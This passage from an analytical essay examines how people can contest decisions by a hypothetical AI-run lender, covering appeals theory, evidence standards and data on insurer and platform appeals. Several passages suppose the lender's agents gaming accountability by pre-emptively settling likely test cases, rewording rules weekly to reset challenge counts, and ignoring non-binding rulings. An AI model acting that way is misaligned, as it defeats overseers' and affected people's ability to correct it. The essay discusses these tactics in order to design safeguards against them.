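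If an automated forum is sufficient for contestability, an organization could answer every challenge without any person directing it. Sparks and Jayaram can accept this for governments, because in their scheme the people's representatives still put the system in place and can change it. The lender's agents write their own rules, so automating its appeals as well would leave the board with only a profit target, and no one in the organization would have the job of hearing what was wrong with it.

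## The structural critique: individual challenges leave the system's course alone

Structural critics of contestation think that people who challenge decisions one at a time can correct those decisions but cannot govern the system that makes them. If the lender keeps its human reviewer, who is fair and quick and can overturn any refusal, these critics would still expect the lender to carry on much as before. Their critique combines several claims, and a reader could accept some and reject others.

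### What individual appeals miss

Challenges usually come after the harm. If the decorator wanted the loan to buy a van for a job starting in May, winning her appeal in August gets her the money but not the job. Some harms also outlast the system that caused them. *Beyond Individual Accountability* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2024) mentions an American state that withdrew an error-prone program for detecting welfare fraud. By then the state had automated much of its social work and its staff had lost skills, and withdrawing the program reversed neither change.

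Challenges also come disproportionately from people with time, money and some knowledge of the rules. Cohen and Suzor (2024) point out in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that many others cannot afford to bring a claim alone. Amsterdam's civil servants worried about a similar bias in complaints. If the lender's agents learned from appeals, those brought by self-employed accountants might lead them to relax the rule on irregular incomes for accountants but not for decorators.

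A reviewer then decides each challenge on its own facts. The decorator may win because she has ten years of bank statements, and the reviewer can treat her as an exception without asking whether the rule makes sense. People interviewed for *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a study of AI in the public sector, thought that individual challenges mainly serve the challenger's own interests and are less likely to change the system. They also doubted that such challenges could help citizens much when the policy built into the system is bad.

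Some harms give nobody enough reason to complain. Suppose the agents add 12 a year to the fees of all 70,000 borrowers for no good reason. The lender gains 840,000 a year, but few borrowers would spend an afternoon trying to get 12 back. Keller and Drake's *Proactive Contestation of AI Decision-making* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) explains a similar difficulty in court. Courts mostly consider how a decision affects particular people, so a system that seriously harms a society is hard to challenge if it harms each person only slightly.

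Sometimes there is no faulty decision to appeal. Each refusal to lend in a town might be defensible by itself, but together the refusals could leave the town's small businesses without credit. Bogiatzis-Gibbons thinks this is a particular problem for accountability, because the fault may lie in the combined effect of a system's decisions.

Finally, critics worry that even an effective appeals desk can make a bad system look legitimate. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* discusses the Oversight Board, a court-like body that Meta set up to review its decisions about what people may post. Such a body can make those decisions less arbitrary, but it cannot justify one company having so much power over public speech.

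Bogiatzis-Gibbons adds that Meta described the board in the language of democracy, including comparisons with a supreme court. Legislators might conclude that democratic control would duplicate what already exists. The danger is plausible, though Bogiatzis-Gibbons gives no example of a legislature that backed down for this reason.

Better individual rights could address part of the critique. A court could order the lender to pay out while an appeal is pending, a free advice service could help people who lack time, and reviewers could be required to treat similar applicants alike. But these changes would not make a charge of 12 worth contesting, or give an approved borrower a way to object to the lender's aim.

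### Organizing a public challenge

Cohen and Suzor want companies' decisions about AI to be open to public contestation, in which groups as well as individuals challenge a decision because it goes against the public interest. They doubt that consultation is a substitute. In one such consultation, Anthropic recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its model Claude. A vote can overlook a harm that only a minority suffers, and the company usually decides who takes part and what they discuss. The lender could convene a panel of borrowers and ask them about the wording of its letters but not about its late fees.

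Public contestation requires that people can organize, that power is divided among several bodies, and that information comes from sources the company does not control.

Groups already campaign against technology companies, but they often need personal contacts or a public scandal to get an answer. Companies also listen more to groups that bring in revenue. Cohen and Suzor therefore want formal routes for groups at every stage, including the writing of rules. One possibility is a data cooperative, which bargains with companies over how they may use its members' data. A cooperative of borrowers could refuse to let the lender search their repayment records for profitable late payers. Because the agents depend on those records, the borrowers together would have some power over the lender's aim that none of them has alone.

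The argument for dividing power comes from constitutional theory. Cohen and Suzor favour many partly independent bodies that check one another, such as auditors, ethics boards and suppliers. These bodies need protection from dismissal, because companies have dissolved or bypassed their ethics boards when it suited them.

Formal powers may also be weaker than they look. In late 2023, the non-profit board that oversaw OpenAI removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, without a clear explanation. Investors objected, staff threatened to resign, and Altman returned while most of the board left. The board had the authority to dismiss him, but it had not persuaded the investors and staff the company depended on.

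The lender has no staff who could threaten to resign. Employees can be an important check on an organization, whether or not they use that power well. Pi and colleagues found that unions, professional associations and groups of employees often contest AI systems before the systems harm anyone, to uphold professional or ethical standards. An organization that replaces its staff with agents loses these early challengers. Having one agent audit another would not divide power much, because both would pursue the same profit target.

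Critics need independent information because a company that is the only source of facts about its system can choose what they see. Cohen and Suzor suggest auditors who sell the company no other services, a right to request information in the public interest, and public databases of incidents. They also mention Turkopticon, a website where people who do small online jobs through Amazon's Mechanical Turk can warn one another about bad jobs. Its organizers also campaign for better conditions. Borrowers could report an unexplained charge of 12 on a similar site in a minute, so they might do it even if none of them would appeal. A consumer group could then see that the lender had charged everyone.

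### Deciding what a system is for

Bogiatzis-Gibbons agrees that holding individuals and organizations accountable is essential, because it encourages them to do better and identifies someone to blame for an injustice. But accountability does not give the public a say in whether an AI system should exist or what it should be for. Experts, companies and standards bodies currently settle many of these questions among themselves.

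"Weak" democratic control, as Bogiatzis-Gibbons calls it, would apply to governments' own use of AI. Governments would have to disclose their systems. An agency would need a specific law before it could use AI to make predictions about people, and could not buy such a system as routinely as word-processing software. A body independent of the executive would supervise the agency.

The Chinese revolutionary leader Sun Yat-sen proposed a separate "control" branch of government that could audit agencies, censure officials and order corrections, and Taiwan has adopted a version of it. A body for AI modeled on this branch could restrict or stop a system without waiting for someone to complain.

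"Strong" control would extend to private companies, including the lender. The public would decide which purposes AI may serve and set binding limits on how companies use it, but would not choose the lender's training data or accuracy targets. A national citizens' assembly might write the first rules. Successor assemblies would meet regularly to consider whether changes in technology justified reopening them, and separate bodies would deal with important sectors such as policing. A body for lending, if there were one, could include borrowers and people whom lenders had refused. They could discuss whether a lender should be allowed to seek out late payers, a question that an appeal against a refusal would not raise.

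One objection is that ordinary citizens don't understand AI well enough. Bogiatzis-Gibbons replies that they would mainly judge values and purposes, with help from experts they could question. This seems reasonable for late fees, since people can judge whether a lender should profit from such fees without knowing how its model works.

Timing is a greater difficulty at an AI-run organization, because the lender's agents could adopt a new aim the week after the assembly met. Somebody would have to monitor the lender between meetings. Bogiatzis-Gibbons does not want the assembly to meet continuously, because it would then compete with parliament for legitimacy. The proposal also does not specify how the bodies would choose their members and vote, so it is hard to tell whether they would resist pressure from the industries they oversee.

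### Power in the infrastructure

Pettit looks for an agent with uncontrolled power and asks how to control it. Radical republicans argue that this overlooks the economic and social structures that give the agent its power. For example, a worker who owns no property may be free to leave any particular employer but still have to work for one. Laws that make it easier to resign would protect her from a bad boss, but she would still depend on employers as a group.

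*A Republican Perspective on Digital Domination* (Hoeksema, 2025) applies this idea to platforms such as Google and Facebook. Platforms become more useful as more people join, so a few tend to grow very large. People and governments then depend on them, and a right to leave or to withhold consent does little for someone with nowhere else to go. People may also get so used to this arrangement that it seems natural. A borrower who assumes that lenders always charge whatever they can get away with will not think of contesting the lender's aim, however good the appeals desk is.

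Hoeksema opens with the example of Twitter, now called X. After buying it in 2022, Elon Musk asked users to vote on whether he should step down as its head. More than 17 million votes were cast, 57.5% of them in favour. Musk stepped down as chief executive the following year but remained the owner. Users got the result they voted for but gained no lasting control over the platform.

A similar problem could arise in lending. If every lender bought its credit data and AI model from the same supplier, the decorator might win her appeal against one lender, only for the next to mark her down for the same reason. Hoeksema argues that the remedy has to change who owns and controls such infrastructure. Communities could run some digital services as a commons, users could own others as cooperatives, and public organizations independent of the government could provide more. Hoeksema would keep competitive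 markets alongside them, partly to prevent the state from controlling everything.

Credit unions already do something like this in lending. Their members own them and elect their boards, so the decorator could vote against a board that wanted to profit from late fees. But having a say in the credit union's aim would not guarantee her fair treatment, so she might still need to appeal. If agents staffed the credit union, its members could know as little about its weekly rule changes as the lender's board does, and members with salaries could outvote those without.

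It also demands more of people. Hoeksema thinks citizens would have to put effort into cooperatives, give up some convenience and press governments to act, but acknowledges that critics may find this unrealistic.

### Turning appeals into rule changes

Other proposals leave ownership unchanged and try to connect challenges to the rules behind the disputed decisions. One would give associations standing, the legal right to bring a case. A consumer association that could sue on behalf of all 70,000 borrowers would have a claim worth 840,000 a year, enough to justify hiring a lawyer.

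Existing forms of group action often fall short of this. Cohen and Suzor explain that courts may require proof of a concrete injury or a separate assessment of each person's loss. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court blocked a claim on behalf of millions of iPhone users partly because each person's loss had to be assessed separately. Wider standing would help, but a court also needs a legal limit to enforce. If no law restricts late fees, the association could sue and still lose. Cohen and Suzor therefore also want groups to have a say in setting the limits.

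Keller and Drake acknowledge that associations appoint themselves to represent the public and often work with profit-seeking law firms. An association might choose the claim that pays best over the one that matters most to borrowers.

Appeals could also lead to rule changes without a lawsuit. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any rule changes that followed. The lender's register might show that reviewers had upheld 140 appeals from people with irregular incomes while the rule stayed the same. The paper also recommends regular reviews of recurring problems and a way to petition for rule changes, with a duty to respond. If the lender had to accept petitions, a borrower it had approved could use one to object to the lender's aim.

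A duty to respond still allows the lender to say no. A stricter duty, which the paper does not propose, would require it to change a rule after a set number of successful challenges, say 50 in a year. The lender could then no longer treat every successful applicant as an exception. But it might avoid the limit by settling with people before the reviewer decided, or its agents might rewrite the rule slightly each week and claim the count had restarted. To prevent this, the count would have to include settlements and cover a group of applicants, such as irregular earners, rather than one version of the rule.

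The threshold would also need to be chosen carefully, because 50 mistakes among 4,000 refusals may be tolerable, whereas 50 among 200 would suggest that the rule is badly wrong. The fiftieth successful challenge should probably trigger an independent review with the power to suspend the rule, rather than force a change automatically.

An aim that has never led to a successful appeal would not trigger this review, so critics also want to examine a system's purpose regularly. Bogiatzis-Gibbons would have governments disclose why they commissioned a system, so that people can see whether it is still used for that purpose. If the lender had to do the same, its board would have to compare its original aims with what the agents were now doing, and might find that it had never stated any purpose except profit.

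### What individual rights contribute

Defenders of individual rights can reply that most of these proposals depend on individual challenges. A register needs appeals to record, and an association needs to hear from people a system has harmed. Kaminski and Urban argue that letting individuals contest decisions reveals whether a system is unfair or arbitrary. An audit may miss such faults if the auditor doesn't know what to look for.

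Rights to see one's own data can also expose wider problems. Cohen and Suzor cite the case of Max Schrems, an Austrian who complained about Facebook sending his data to the United States. In 2015 the Court of Justice of the EU struck down the arrangement that thousands of companies had used for such transfers.

Individual cases also give campaigners a way into court. The Verfassungsblog article describes how public interest groups look for an individual case that they are likely to win and that raises a general issue. OQ's dispute with SCHUFA changed how the law treats credit scores across the EU. Few groups can afford test cases, which also work best alongside other pressure. In Australia, complaints, press coverage, a class action and official inquiries together exposed the unlawful Robodebt welfare scheme.

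*Beyond Explanation* (2026) defends individuals' rights to evidence about decisions, but it agrees with the critics that such rights complement structural reforms and cannot replace them. The remaining disagreement is about how much individual rights achieve without those collective reforms.

An organization can prevent a test case by giving the challenger what she wants, as SCHUFA almost did by erasing OQ's score. The lender's agents might do this more systematically, by estimating which applicants would make the strongest test cases and approving their loans before a court could rule. Those applicants would be satisfied, but the rule would stay in place. A public register would need to include such settlements, because otherwise nobody else might hear about the challenges most likely to change the rule.

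## What a challenger must show to overturn a decision

A register can record a successful challenge only after somebody shows that a decision was wrong. This requires evidence and a standard for judging the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues work out what evidence is needed when the standard is the organization's own.

Suppose the lender approves applicants only if its model estimates their chance of repaying at above 0.70. The model lowers the scores of people with irregular incomes but does not exclude them. The decorator scores 0.66, so the lender refuses her.

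### Three versions of the decision

The lender wants to lend to people who will repay, but it can't know in advance who they are. It has to go by how often people with similar data repay, and because it doesn't know that rate exactly, it uses a model to estimate it. Freiesleben and colleagues define a separate decision for each of these stages, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal.

| Decision | In symbols | For the decorator |
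|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | *d*∗ = *y* | Approve her if she would in fact repay |
| Epistemically correct | *d*(*x*) = 1 if *p*(*x*) > *t*, otherwise 0 | Approve her if people with her true data repay often enough |
| Actual | *d̂*(*x̃*) = 1 if *p̂*(*x̃*) > *t*, otherwise 0 | Approve her if the model's estimate, based on the data in her file, is high enough |

Here *y* is 1 if she would repay and 0 if not, *x* is the true data about her, *p*(*x*) is the real chance that someone with those data repays, and *t* is the threshold of 0.70. The tilde marks data as the lender recorded them, and the hat marks the model's output.

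A decision is normatively contestable if *d̂*(*x̃*) ≠ *d*∗, meaning that the lender misjudged whether the applicant would repay. It is epistemically contestable if *d̂*(*x̃*) ≠ *d*(*x*), meaning that the lender's decision differs from the one the applicant's true data support. "Normative" is slightly misleading here, because it refers to whatever principle the lender has adopted, good or bad.

A refusal can be epistemically correct and still normatively wrong. If the decorator's real chance of repaying is 0.66, the lender is right by its own threshold to refuse her, although about two in three people like her would repay. The lender's 3,000 wrong refusals are epistemic errors. If the other 27,000 people it refused had an average chance of 0.50, about 13,500 of them would have repaid. None of them can prove they would have, because the lender never gave them a loan. Most challengers therefore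 have to argue about what the data support.

### Why explanations are weak evidence

Many researchers have hoped that explanations of a model would give people grounds for a challenge. Freiesleben and colleagues examine three common kinds:

- A counterfactual explanation describes a small change in someone's data that would have reversed the decision.
- LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) tries out many slight variations on her data and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores. The weights in the formula show whether each factor raises or lowers the score for people close to her.
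- An anchor is a set of conditions that almost always produces the same decision for similar people, whatever else about them changes.

A model's decisions might conflict with common sense. In one study using a well-known set of German credit records, a model refused an applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved her for 1,382. An analysis using LIME, a tool for explaining individual predictions, confirmed that asking for more money raised the score. Something is clearly wrong with this model, but the mistake could be either the refusal at 1,344 or the approval at 1,382. If it is the approval, the applicant has found an error that favours other applicants, and her own refusal should stand.

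The researchers prove that this problem is general. Even if the common-sense rule is right, a conflict with a counterfactual or an anchor shows only that the model makes a wrong decision about somebody with similar data. A conflict with LIME may not show even that. In one of their constructed examples, the model's estimate falls where the true chance rises, but both stay above the threshold for everyone with similar data, so every decision is correct. An applicant who met a condition that really was sufficient for approval could win without an anchor, but few conditions are sufficient. A high salary, for example, is not enough for someone deep in debt.

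The German example also makes the method look a little better than it is. The researchers deliberately used an overfitted model, one that had learned the quirks of its training data. Its decisions were correct for 68% of the people it was tested on, while approving everyone would have been correct for 70%. A better model would probably produce fewer explanations this odd, leaving challengers with even fewer grounds to object.

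Huang and Grote agree that counterfactuals are usually poor evidence but make an exception. If an employer's model would have offered a man an interview had he been white, he has grounds to demand that the employer revoke its decision. This does not contradict the proofs. A model could use race and still predict job performance or repayment accurately, so the decision would break the law without being an error by the organization's own standard. *Am I Being Treated Fairly?* (2025) likewise argues that individuals have a right to information they can use to contest a decision and get redress if it proves discriminatory.

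Finding the right counterfactual is difficult. A model might reject a black woman whom it would also have rejected as a white woman or a black man, but would have accepted as a white man. Someone checking for discrimination therefore has to test combinations of characteristics, and five suspect characteristics already produce 31 combinations.

Huang and Grote would let people ask the model several questions of their choice, so that an organization could not disclose only the harmless answers. The number of questions would have to be limited, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information. They would also provide case workers, because people may not realize which facts about themselves matter.

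### Equally good models that disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that they think can justify reversing a decision. One comes from how developers build models. Training involves many choices that nobody can fully justify, such as the random numbers that start the process. Suppose the lender's agents train ten models that differ only in such choices and predict repayment equally well overall. Seven would approve the decorator, but the lender happens to use one of the three that would refuse her. Researchers call this disagreement predictive multiplicity.

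If she ought to get the loan, three of the ten models are wrong about her. If she ought not to, seven are. Either way, at least three in ten are wrong, so a model picked at random from such a set misjudges her with a probability of at least

min(0.7, 0.3) = 0.3.

This estimate is rough because it uses only ten models, and on average it is too low. It also assumes that the data in her file are correct.

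Models can share a mistake, so the result does not mean that she has a 70% chance of deserving the loan. If all ten were trained on records with hardly any people with irregular incomes, all ten might wrongly refuse her, and the bound would be zero. The bound can never exceed 0.5, since it is the smaller of two shares, so disagreement alone can't show that a refusal is more likely to be wrong than right.

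Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision. Predictive multiplicity seems strong enough only to trigger a review. To overturn the decision, the decorator needs a further principle, such as that nobody should lose a loan because of a random number.

The spread of the scores also matters. If all ten lie between 0.68 and 0.72, she is a borderline case, and any threshold will produce some of those. If they run from 0.45 to 0.90, the lender's records probably contain too little about people like her to support a confident refusal. She could then argue that a person should review her application properly.

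The models have to be a random sample of those the lender could reasonably have used, and whoever draws the sample must not look at her data first. Otherwise the lender or her adviser could pick ten models that give the decision they want. The lender's old weekly versions would not be suitable, because each was trained on different repayment records.

### Wrong data about the person

Now suppose she is the decorator whose income the lender recorded as 13,000 instead of 31,000. With the right figure, the same model gives her a score of 0.74, and she should get the loan. This is the strongest of the three arguments, because the lender can reject it only by doubting the model it relies on. But the error must have changed the decision. If the corrected score were 0.69, the lender would still need to correct her file, but the refusal would stand.

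To argue that a wrong figure affected the decision, a challenger has to see her file and find out what the model does with the corrected figure. Freiesleben and colleagues use the term "what-if access" for letting a person choose a limited number of alternative inputs and see the resulting scores. Huang and Grote argue that counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to find errors in a person's record. In their example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. A counterfactual about her debts would expose the mistake, but the bank might equally send her one about something else. It would do better to show her the record and ask whether it is right.

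For a self-employed person there may be no single right income figure. If the decorator earned 31,000 last year and 9,000 the year before, a two-year average of 20,000 might give her 0.69. She and the lender could agree on every payment she received and still disagree about which income figure belongs in the file. Correcting a typing mistake won't settle that dispute, because it is about the lender's rule for measuring income.

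### Evidence that the lender never considered

Suppose instead that the decorator's file is accurate and 0.66 is exactly right for people with her data. She can still win by adding something that the model does not take into account, such as her ten years of paying rent on time. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence.

Of 1,000 applicants with the same data in their files, suppose 660 would repay and 340 would not. If 60% of those who would repay and 25% of those who would not have a perfect rent record, that is 396 and 85 people respectively. Among applicants like her with a perfect rent record, the chance of repaying is then 396 / (396 + 85), or about 0.82, which is well above the threshold.

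Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a principle that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence, and with a proof that basing decisions on more evidence does not increase errors on average. The proof assumes that the lender knows the true chances. It also treats every error as equally bad, which fits a threshold of 0.50 but not one of 0.70.

For example, suppose the lender approves 100 people who each have a 0.72 chance of repaying, and 28 of them default. New evidence would have split them into 50 people with a 0.82 chance and 50 with a 0.62 chance. The lender would then have approved the first group, 9 of whom would have defaulted, and refused the second, 31 of whom would have repaid. It would have made 40 errors instead of 28.

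The result also holds when errors are weighted by their cost. A threshold of 0.70 makes sense for a lender that loses 2,800 on a default and earns 1,200 on a repaid loan. For that lender, errors cost 78,400 without the new evidence and 62,400 with it. More evidence therefore serves the lender's purposes, but the savings may come from rejecting more people who would have repaid.

In practice, the decorator cannot know the 60% or the 25%, and the lender may not know them either if it has never collected rent records. She has to persuade someone that her record matters enough, and Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to end in negotiation. An AI-run lender might be good at part of this, since its agents could read ten years of bank statements in seconds.

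A challenger may also find it hard to know what evidence to send. Huang and Grote imagine a man called Yaojun. A hospital's model rates him as likely to suffer from chronic fatigue because he is vegan and vegans often lack iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. His diagnosis undermines the prediction, but he can only point this out if he understands the connection.

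### Getting hold of the evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people some right to all this. Article 22 lets people express their point of view, which could include sending in a rent record. The duty to explain a decision could cover letting them test how different inputs would change the result and showing them where models disagree. The argument is reasonable but ambitious, and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling on access to the logic of a decision did not establish so broad a right. Lenders would object to the cost of training extra models and the risk of exposing trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if an organization can't support a proper challenge, perhaps it should not automate the decision.

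Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, describe how far practice can fall short of this even in court. They interviewed 17 people working in or with public defense in the United States about software that helps convict people, such as facial recognition and DNA analysis. Laboratories often ran the DNA software only on the prosecution's theory of the crime, and defenders usually lacked the access and training to run it on their own. One interviewee asked a company for its bug reports and learned there were none. When judges did allow close scrutiny, prosecutors and companies sometimes withdrew the evidence, so defenders could no longer test the software in that case.

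Challengers with access to evidence about the system seem to win more often. *Beyond Explanation* examines 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Among those that had ended, challengers with at least some access to such evidence won 101 of 109, and those without any won 1 of 11. The author warns that these disputes are far from a random sample. In borderline cases, the author also recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if their claims stayed general. Challengers with specific claims would probably win more often anyway, so the figures may overstate how closely access and success are linked.

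In six of the losing cases, challengers suing online platforms had full access to evidence but lost because American law shields platforms from that kind of liability. These cases show that even good evidence does not help a challenger whose complaint the law does not recognize.

### Whose standard

*A Framework to Contest and Justify Algorithmic Decisions* (Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer, 2021) describes an older approach, which starts from norms instead of probabilities. As Freiesleben and colleagues describe it, people contest a decision by appealing to norms, and an interactive tool called Algocate produces evidence for and against it. Freiesleben and colleagues like the idea but think it would be hard to use, because somebody would have to write out every norm in formal logic and rank the strength of every argument.

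*Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) develops a similar idea as a formal dialogue. A bank might argue that someone over 18 cannot have a youth loan. The applicant could reply that unemployed people under 25 are exempt, which defeats the bank's argument if the rules contain that exception. The bank might then produce an identity card showing that the applicant is 26. Whoever runs out of strong enough arguments loses. The applicant may also argue that a decision is unfair or that the bank has picked the wrong norm. An institution that automated these dialogues would need a fixed list of permitted arguments, but people could contest the list too.

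This leaves more room for disagreement about standards than Freiesleben and colleagues do. They leave ethical objections to other researchers, though they acknowledge that a decision can be epistemically correct and still reflect discrimination in the data. Researchers at the University of Melbourne ask on what grounds anyone can contest a decision if the algorithm worked as programmed. On the formal account, the decorator has no grounds if her data and the model are right and she has nothing to add.

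Freiesleben and colleagues also assume that both sides want the same thing. The applicant wants to show that she will repay, and the lender wants to lend to people who will. They recognize that many real disputes are not like this. The invented lender makes more money from people who pay late, so ten years of punctual rent payments might count against the decorator. Unless the lender also has a written policy of lending to people who are likely to repay, holding it to its own standard would not help her.

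### What it takes to challenge a rule

The decorator needs evidence about many people to show that the lender is wrong to mark down irregular earners. In 2023 iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, paid $365,000 to settle a case brought by the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The agency compared results across applicants and found that the company's hiring software had filtered out older ones. A single rejected applicant could not have seen this from her own result.

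The lender's records could provide similar evidence. If the model gave a group of approved irregular earners scores of about 0.72 and 85% of them repaid, its scores are probably too low for people like them. But approved applicants may differ from refused ones, and the lender has no repayment records for anyone it refused. To get that evidence, the lender could run a trial, lending to 500 randomly chosen irregular earners who scored between 0.60 and 0.70. If 400 repaid, the repayment rate would be 80%, give or take about 3.5 percentage points, and the lender would have been wrong by its own standard. No applicant can run such a trial, so a board or a regulator would have to order it.

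The threshold, by contrast, depends on whose losses count. The lender loses 2,800 on a default and earns 1,200 on a good loan, so it should approve anyone whose chance of repaying is above 2,800 / (2,800 + 1,200), or 0.70. Suppose a wrong refusal also costs the applicant 1,600, perhaps because she loses a job she needed a van for. If the lender had to count her loss too, the threshold would fall to 2,800 / (2,800 + 1,200 + 1,600), or 0.50, and the decorator would get her loan with a score of 0.66. Counting the harm that a default does to borrowers would push the threshold back up. Data can help estimate these costs but can't settle whether the lender has to count them.

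### What it takes to challenge an aim

Somebody who objects to the lender's aim first has to find out what it is. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolarova and Schmude, 2025) points out that people deciding whether to contest need to know a system's purpose as well as how it processes data. Most research on explaining AI has concentrated on the processing. Even if the lender's agents kept no record of their reasons, the purpose might show up in the accounts as a growing share of income from late fees.

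Explanations may be more useful here than in an individual appeal. Suppose the decorator uses her what-if access to add two late payments to her record, and her score goes up. That does little to justify reversing her refusal, but it is a very good reason to ask what the lender is looking for. One odd result might only mean that the model is badly trained, as in the German example, but an accident would be much less likely if hundreds of applicants got the same result.

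The lender might then admit that it prefers late payers and say that this is how it makes its money. The challenger would have to show that the practice breaks a law or a promise the lender has made, or persuade people that it is unacceptable anyway, because more evidence about who repays would not rebut the lender's defense. She would also need a forum with the authority to consider her argument.

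## Who appeals, who reviews, and how often appeals succeed

Most people who could appeal a decision never do, so good evidence doesn't help them. Some of the best figures on this come from Medicare Advantage, through which private insurers cover 33 million Americans on Medicare, the federal health program mainly for older people. Nearly all of them need the insurer's approval before certain kinds of care, such as chemotherapy or a hospital stay. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organization KFF, gives the numbers at each stage.

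| Stage in 2024 | Number | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the insurers decided | 52.8 million | |
| Requests they denied in full or in part | 4.1 million | 7.7% |
| Denials that patients or their doctors appealed | about 470,000 | 11.5% |
| Denials the insurers then reversed in full or in part | about 380,000 | 80.7% |

Appeals therefore changed about 9% of the denials. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million.

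Carelessness by some insurers may contribute to the 80.7% reversal rate, but KFF points out that the first request may also have lacked a document the insurer needed. In that case, the insurer's first answer would have been reasonable given the file it had, though the patient still had to wait. Appeal and reversal rates also differ widely between companies. Patients and doctors appealed 1.6% of denials at Kaiser and 19.9% at CVS, and the share of appeals that succeeded ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene.

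Newer figures are lower. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in 2025. That figure covers only six large insurers and leaves out urgent requests, so it doesn't show that appeals have become harder to win. The insurers also did not have to publish how many appeals they received, so nobody can calculate from these figures what share of all denials they reversed.

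Insurers use AI to review some requests, and in 2025 they answered half of the non-urgent ones within about a day. KFF thinks technology probably explains part of that speed. The published figures don't separate denials involving AI from the rest, so they can't show how often the AI was wrong. They are still evidence of how appeals work when an organization makes millions of decisions, as a large AI-run organization would.

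### Complaints about social media moderation

Social media platforms automate more of their decisions and hear far more appeals. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users complain for free when a platform removes a post, suspends an account or refuses to take down something a user has reported. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users challenged 165 million decisions this way in the law's first two years, and that platforms reversed 30% of them.

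The Danish government report *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, 2026) compares eight platforms in the second half of 2025, including these five.

| Platform | Complaints per month | Share reversed | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 2,513,000 | 46% | 1.9 hours |
| Instagram | 1,413,000 | 40% | 12 minutes |
| Facebook | 1,082,000 | 30% | 1.1 hours |
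| X | 105,000 | 6% | 104 hours |
| LinkedIn | 25,000 | 69% | 7 hours |

The figure for X is so low mainly because three out of four complaints there never reached a decision. X reversed its original decision in roughly a quarter of those that did.

Calculating the share of decisions that people complain about also requires the total number of decisions. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the numbers that platforms give the public and the EU. TikTok classed 91% of the moderation actions it entered in the EU's database as fully automated. For the second half of 2025, it counted 259 million actions on its own initiative in its published report but 169 million in the database, although the two should match. The 15 million complaints it received were about 6% of the first number or 9% of the second. Both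 percentages are rough because some complaints are about decisions TikTok made after another user's report, which neither count includes.

TikTok puts the precision of its automated moderation at 97.6%, so about 2.4% of the items the system flags do not break the rules. TikTok reversed about 6.9 million decisions after complaints, equal to 2.7% of the larger count of its actions. The two figures don't cover exactly the same decisions, but together they suggest that the system probably makes more mistakes than TikTok reports, or that TikTok was lenient in some of its reversals. Otherwise, every user whom TikTok treated wrongly would have to have complained and won, which is hard to believe.

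Other figures are even less certain. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which also uses the platforms' official reports, counts 7 million complaints to YouTube in the half-year and says YouTube reversed its decision in 9.6% of them. The Danish report counts about 400,000 complaints, with 27% of decisions reversed. YouTube reports some of its advertising separately, which may explain the difference. Maynard finds that the very large platforms that disclosed outcomes, including shops such as Amazon, reversed their decisions in 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints.

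An average like this may not hold for a particular group of users. HateAid, an organization that campaigns against online hate, tested how platforms handle reports of illegal content. In its tests, 24% of internal complaints about negative decisions succeeded in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025, according to *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a question from a member of the European Parliament (Arimont, 2026).

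### Appeals to an outside body

Users can also take a dispute with a platform to an independent body certified by a national regulator, but few do. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that the platforms decided. The independent bodies ruled against the platform in 85.5% of the disputes they decided, more than twice the rate at which platforms reversed their own decisions.

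Platforms may judge their own decisions too kindly, but this figure is weak evidence of that, because an outside body can rule against a platform without having looked at the disputed post. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 10,300 decisions made by one such body between April 2025 and March 2026. In 7,378 of them, the centre ruled for the user by default because the platform never sent the disputed material. In the 2,907 cases where its staff could review the content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Counting the defaults as wins for users would raise that to 88%.

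A default ruling may do little for the user who gets it. Platforms have to engage with the outside bodies in good faith, but they don't have to follow the bodies' decisions. Users asked Appeals Centre Europe to review more than 5,000 account suspensions that fell within its remit, but it could examine fewer than 150. It does not get consistent information on whether platforms carry out its decisions, and it says frustrated users who expected more from the process write to it every week.

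Another body, User Rights in Berlin, checks what happens after it rules. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the cases it concluded. Complainants got what they had asked for in 69% of cases against TikTok, but in fewer than 7% of cases against Meta's platforms. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in showing that such bodies are needed, but the low figure for Meta does not make their organization look effective.

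An appeal can succeed in three senses. A reviewer may agree with the challenger, the challenger may win by default because the organization did not respond, or the organization may change its decision. Only the last would get the decorator her loan. The invented lender's agents could easily send an outside body every file it asked for, so default rulings could become rare. But if the rulings don't bind the lender, its agents could equally learn that sending nothing has no consequences for it.

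### How many errors appeals correct

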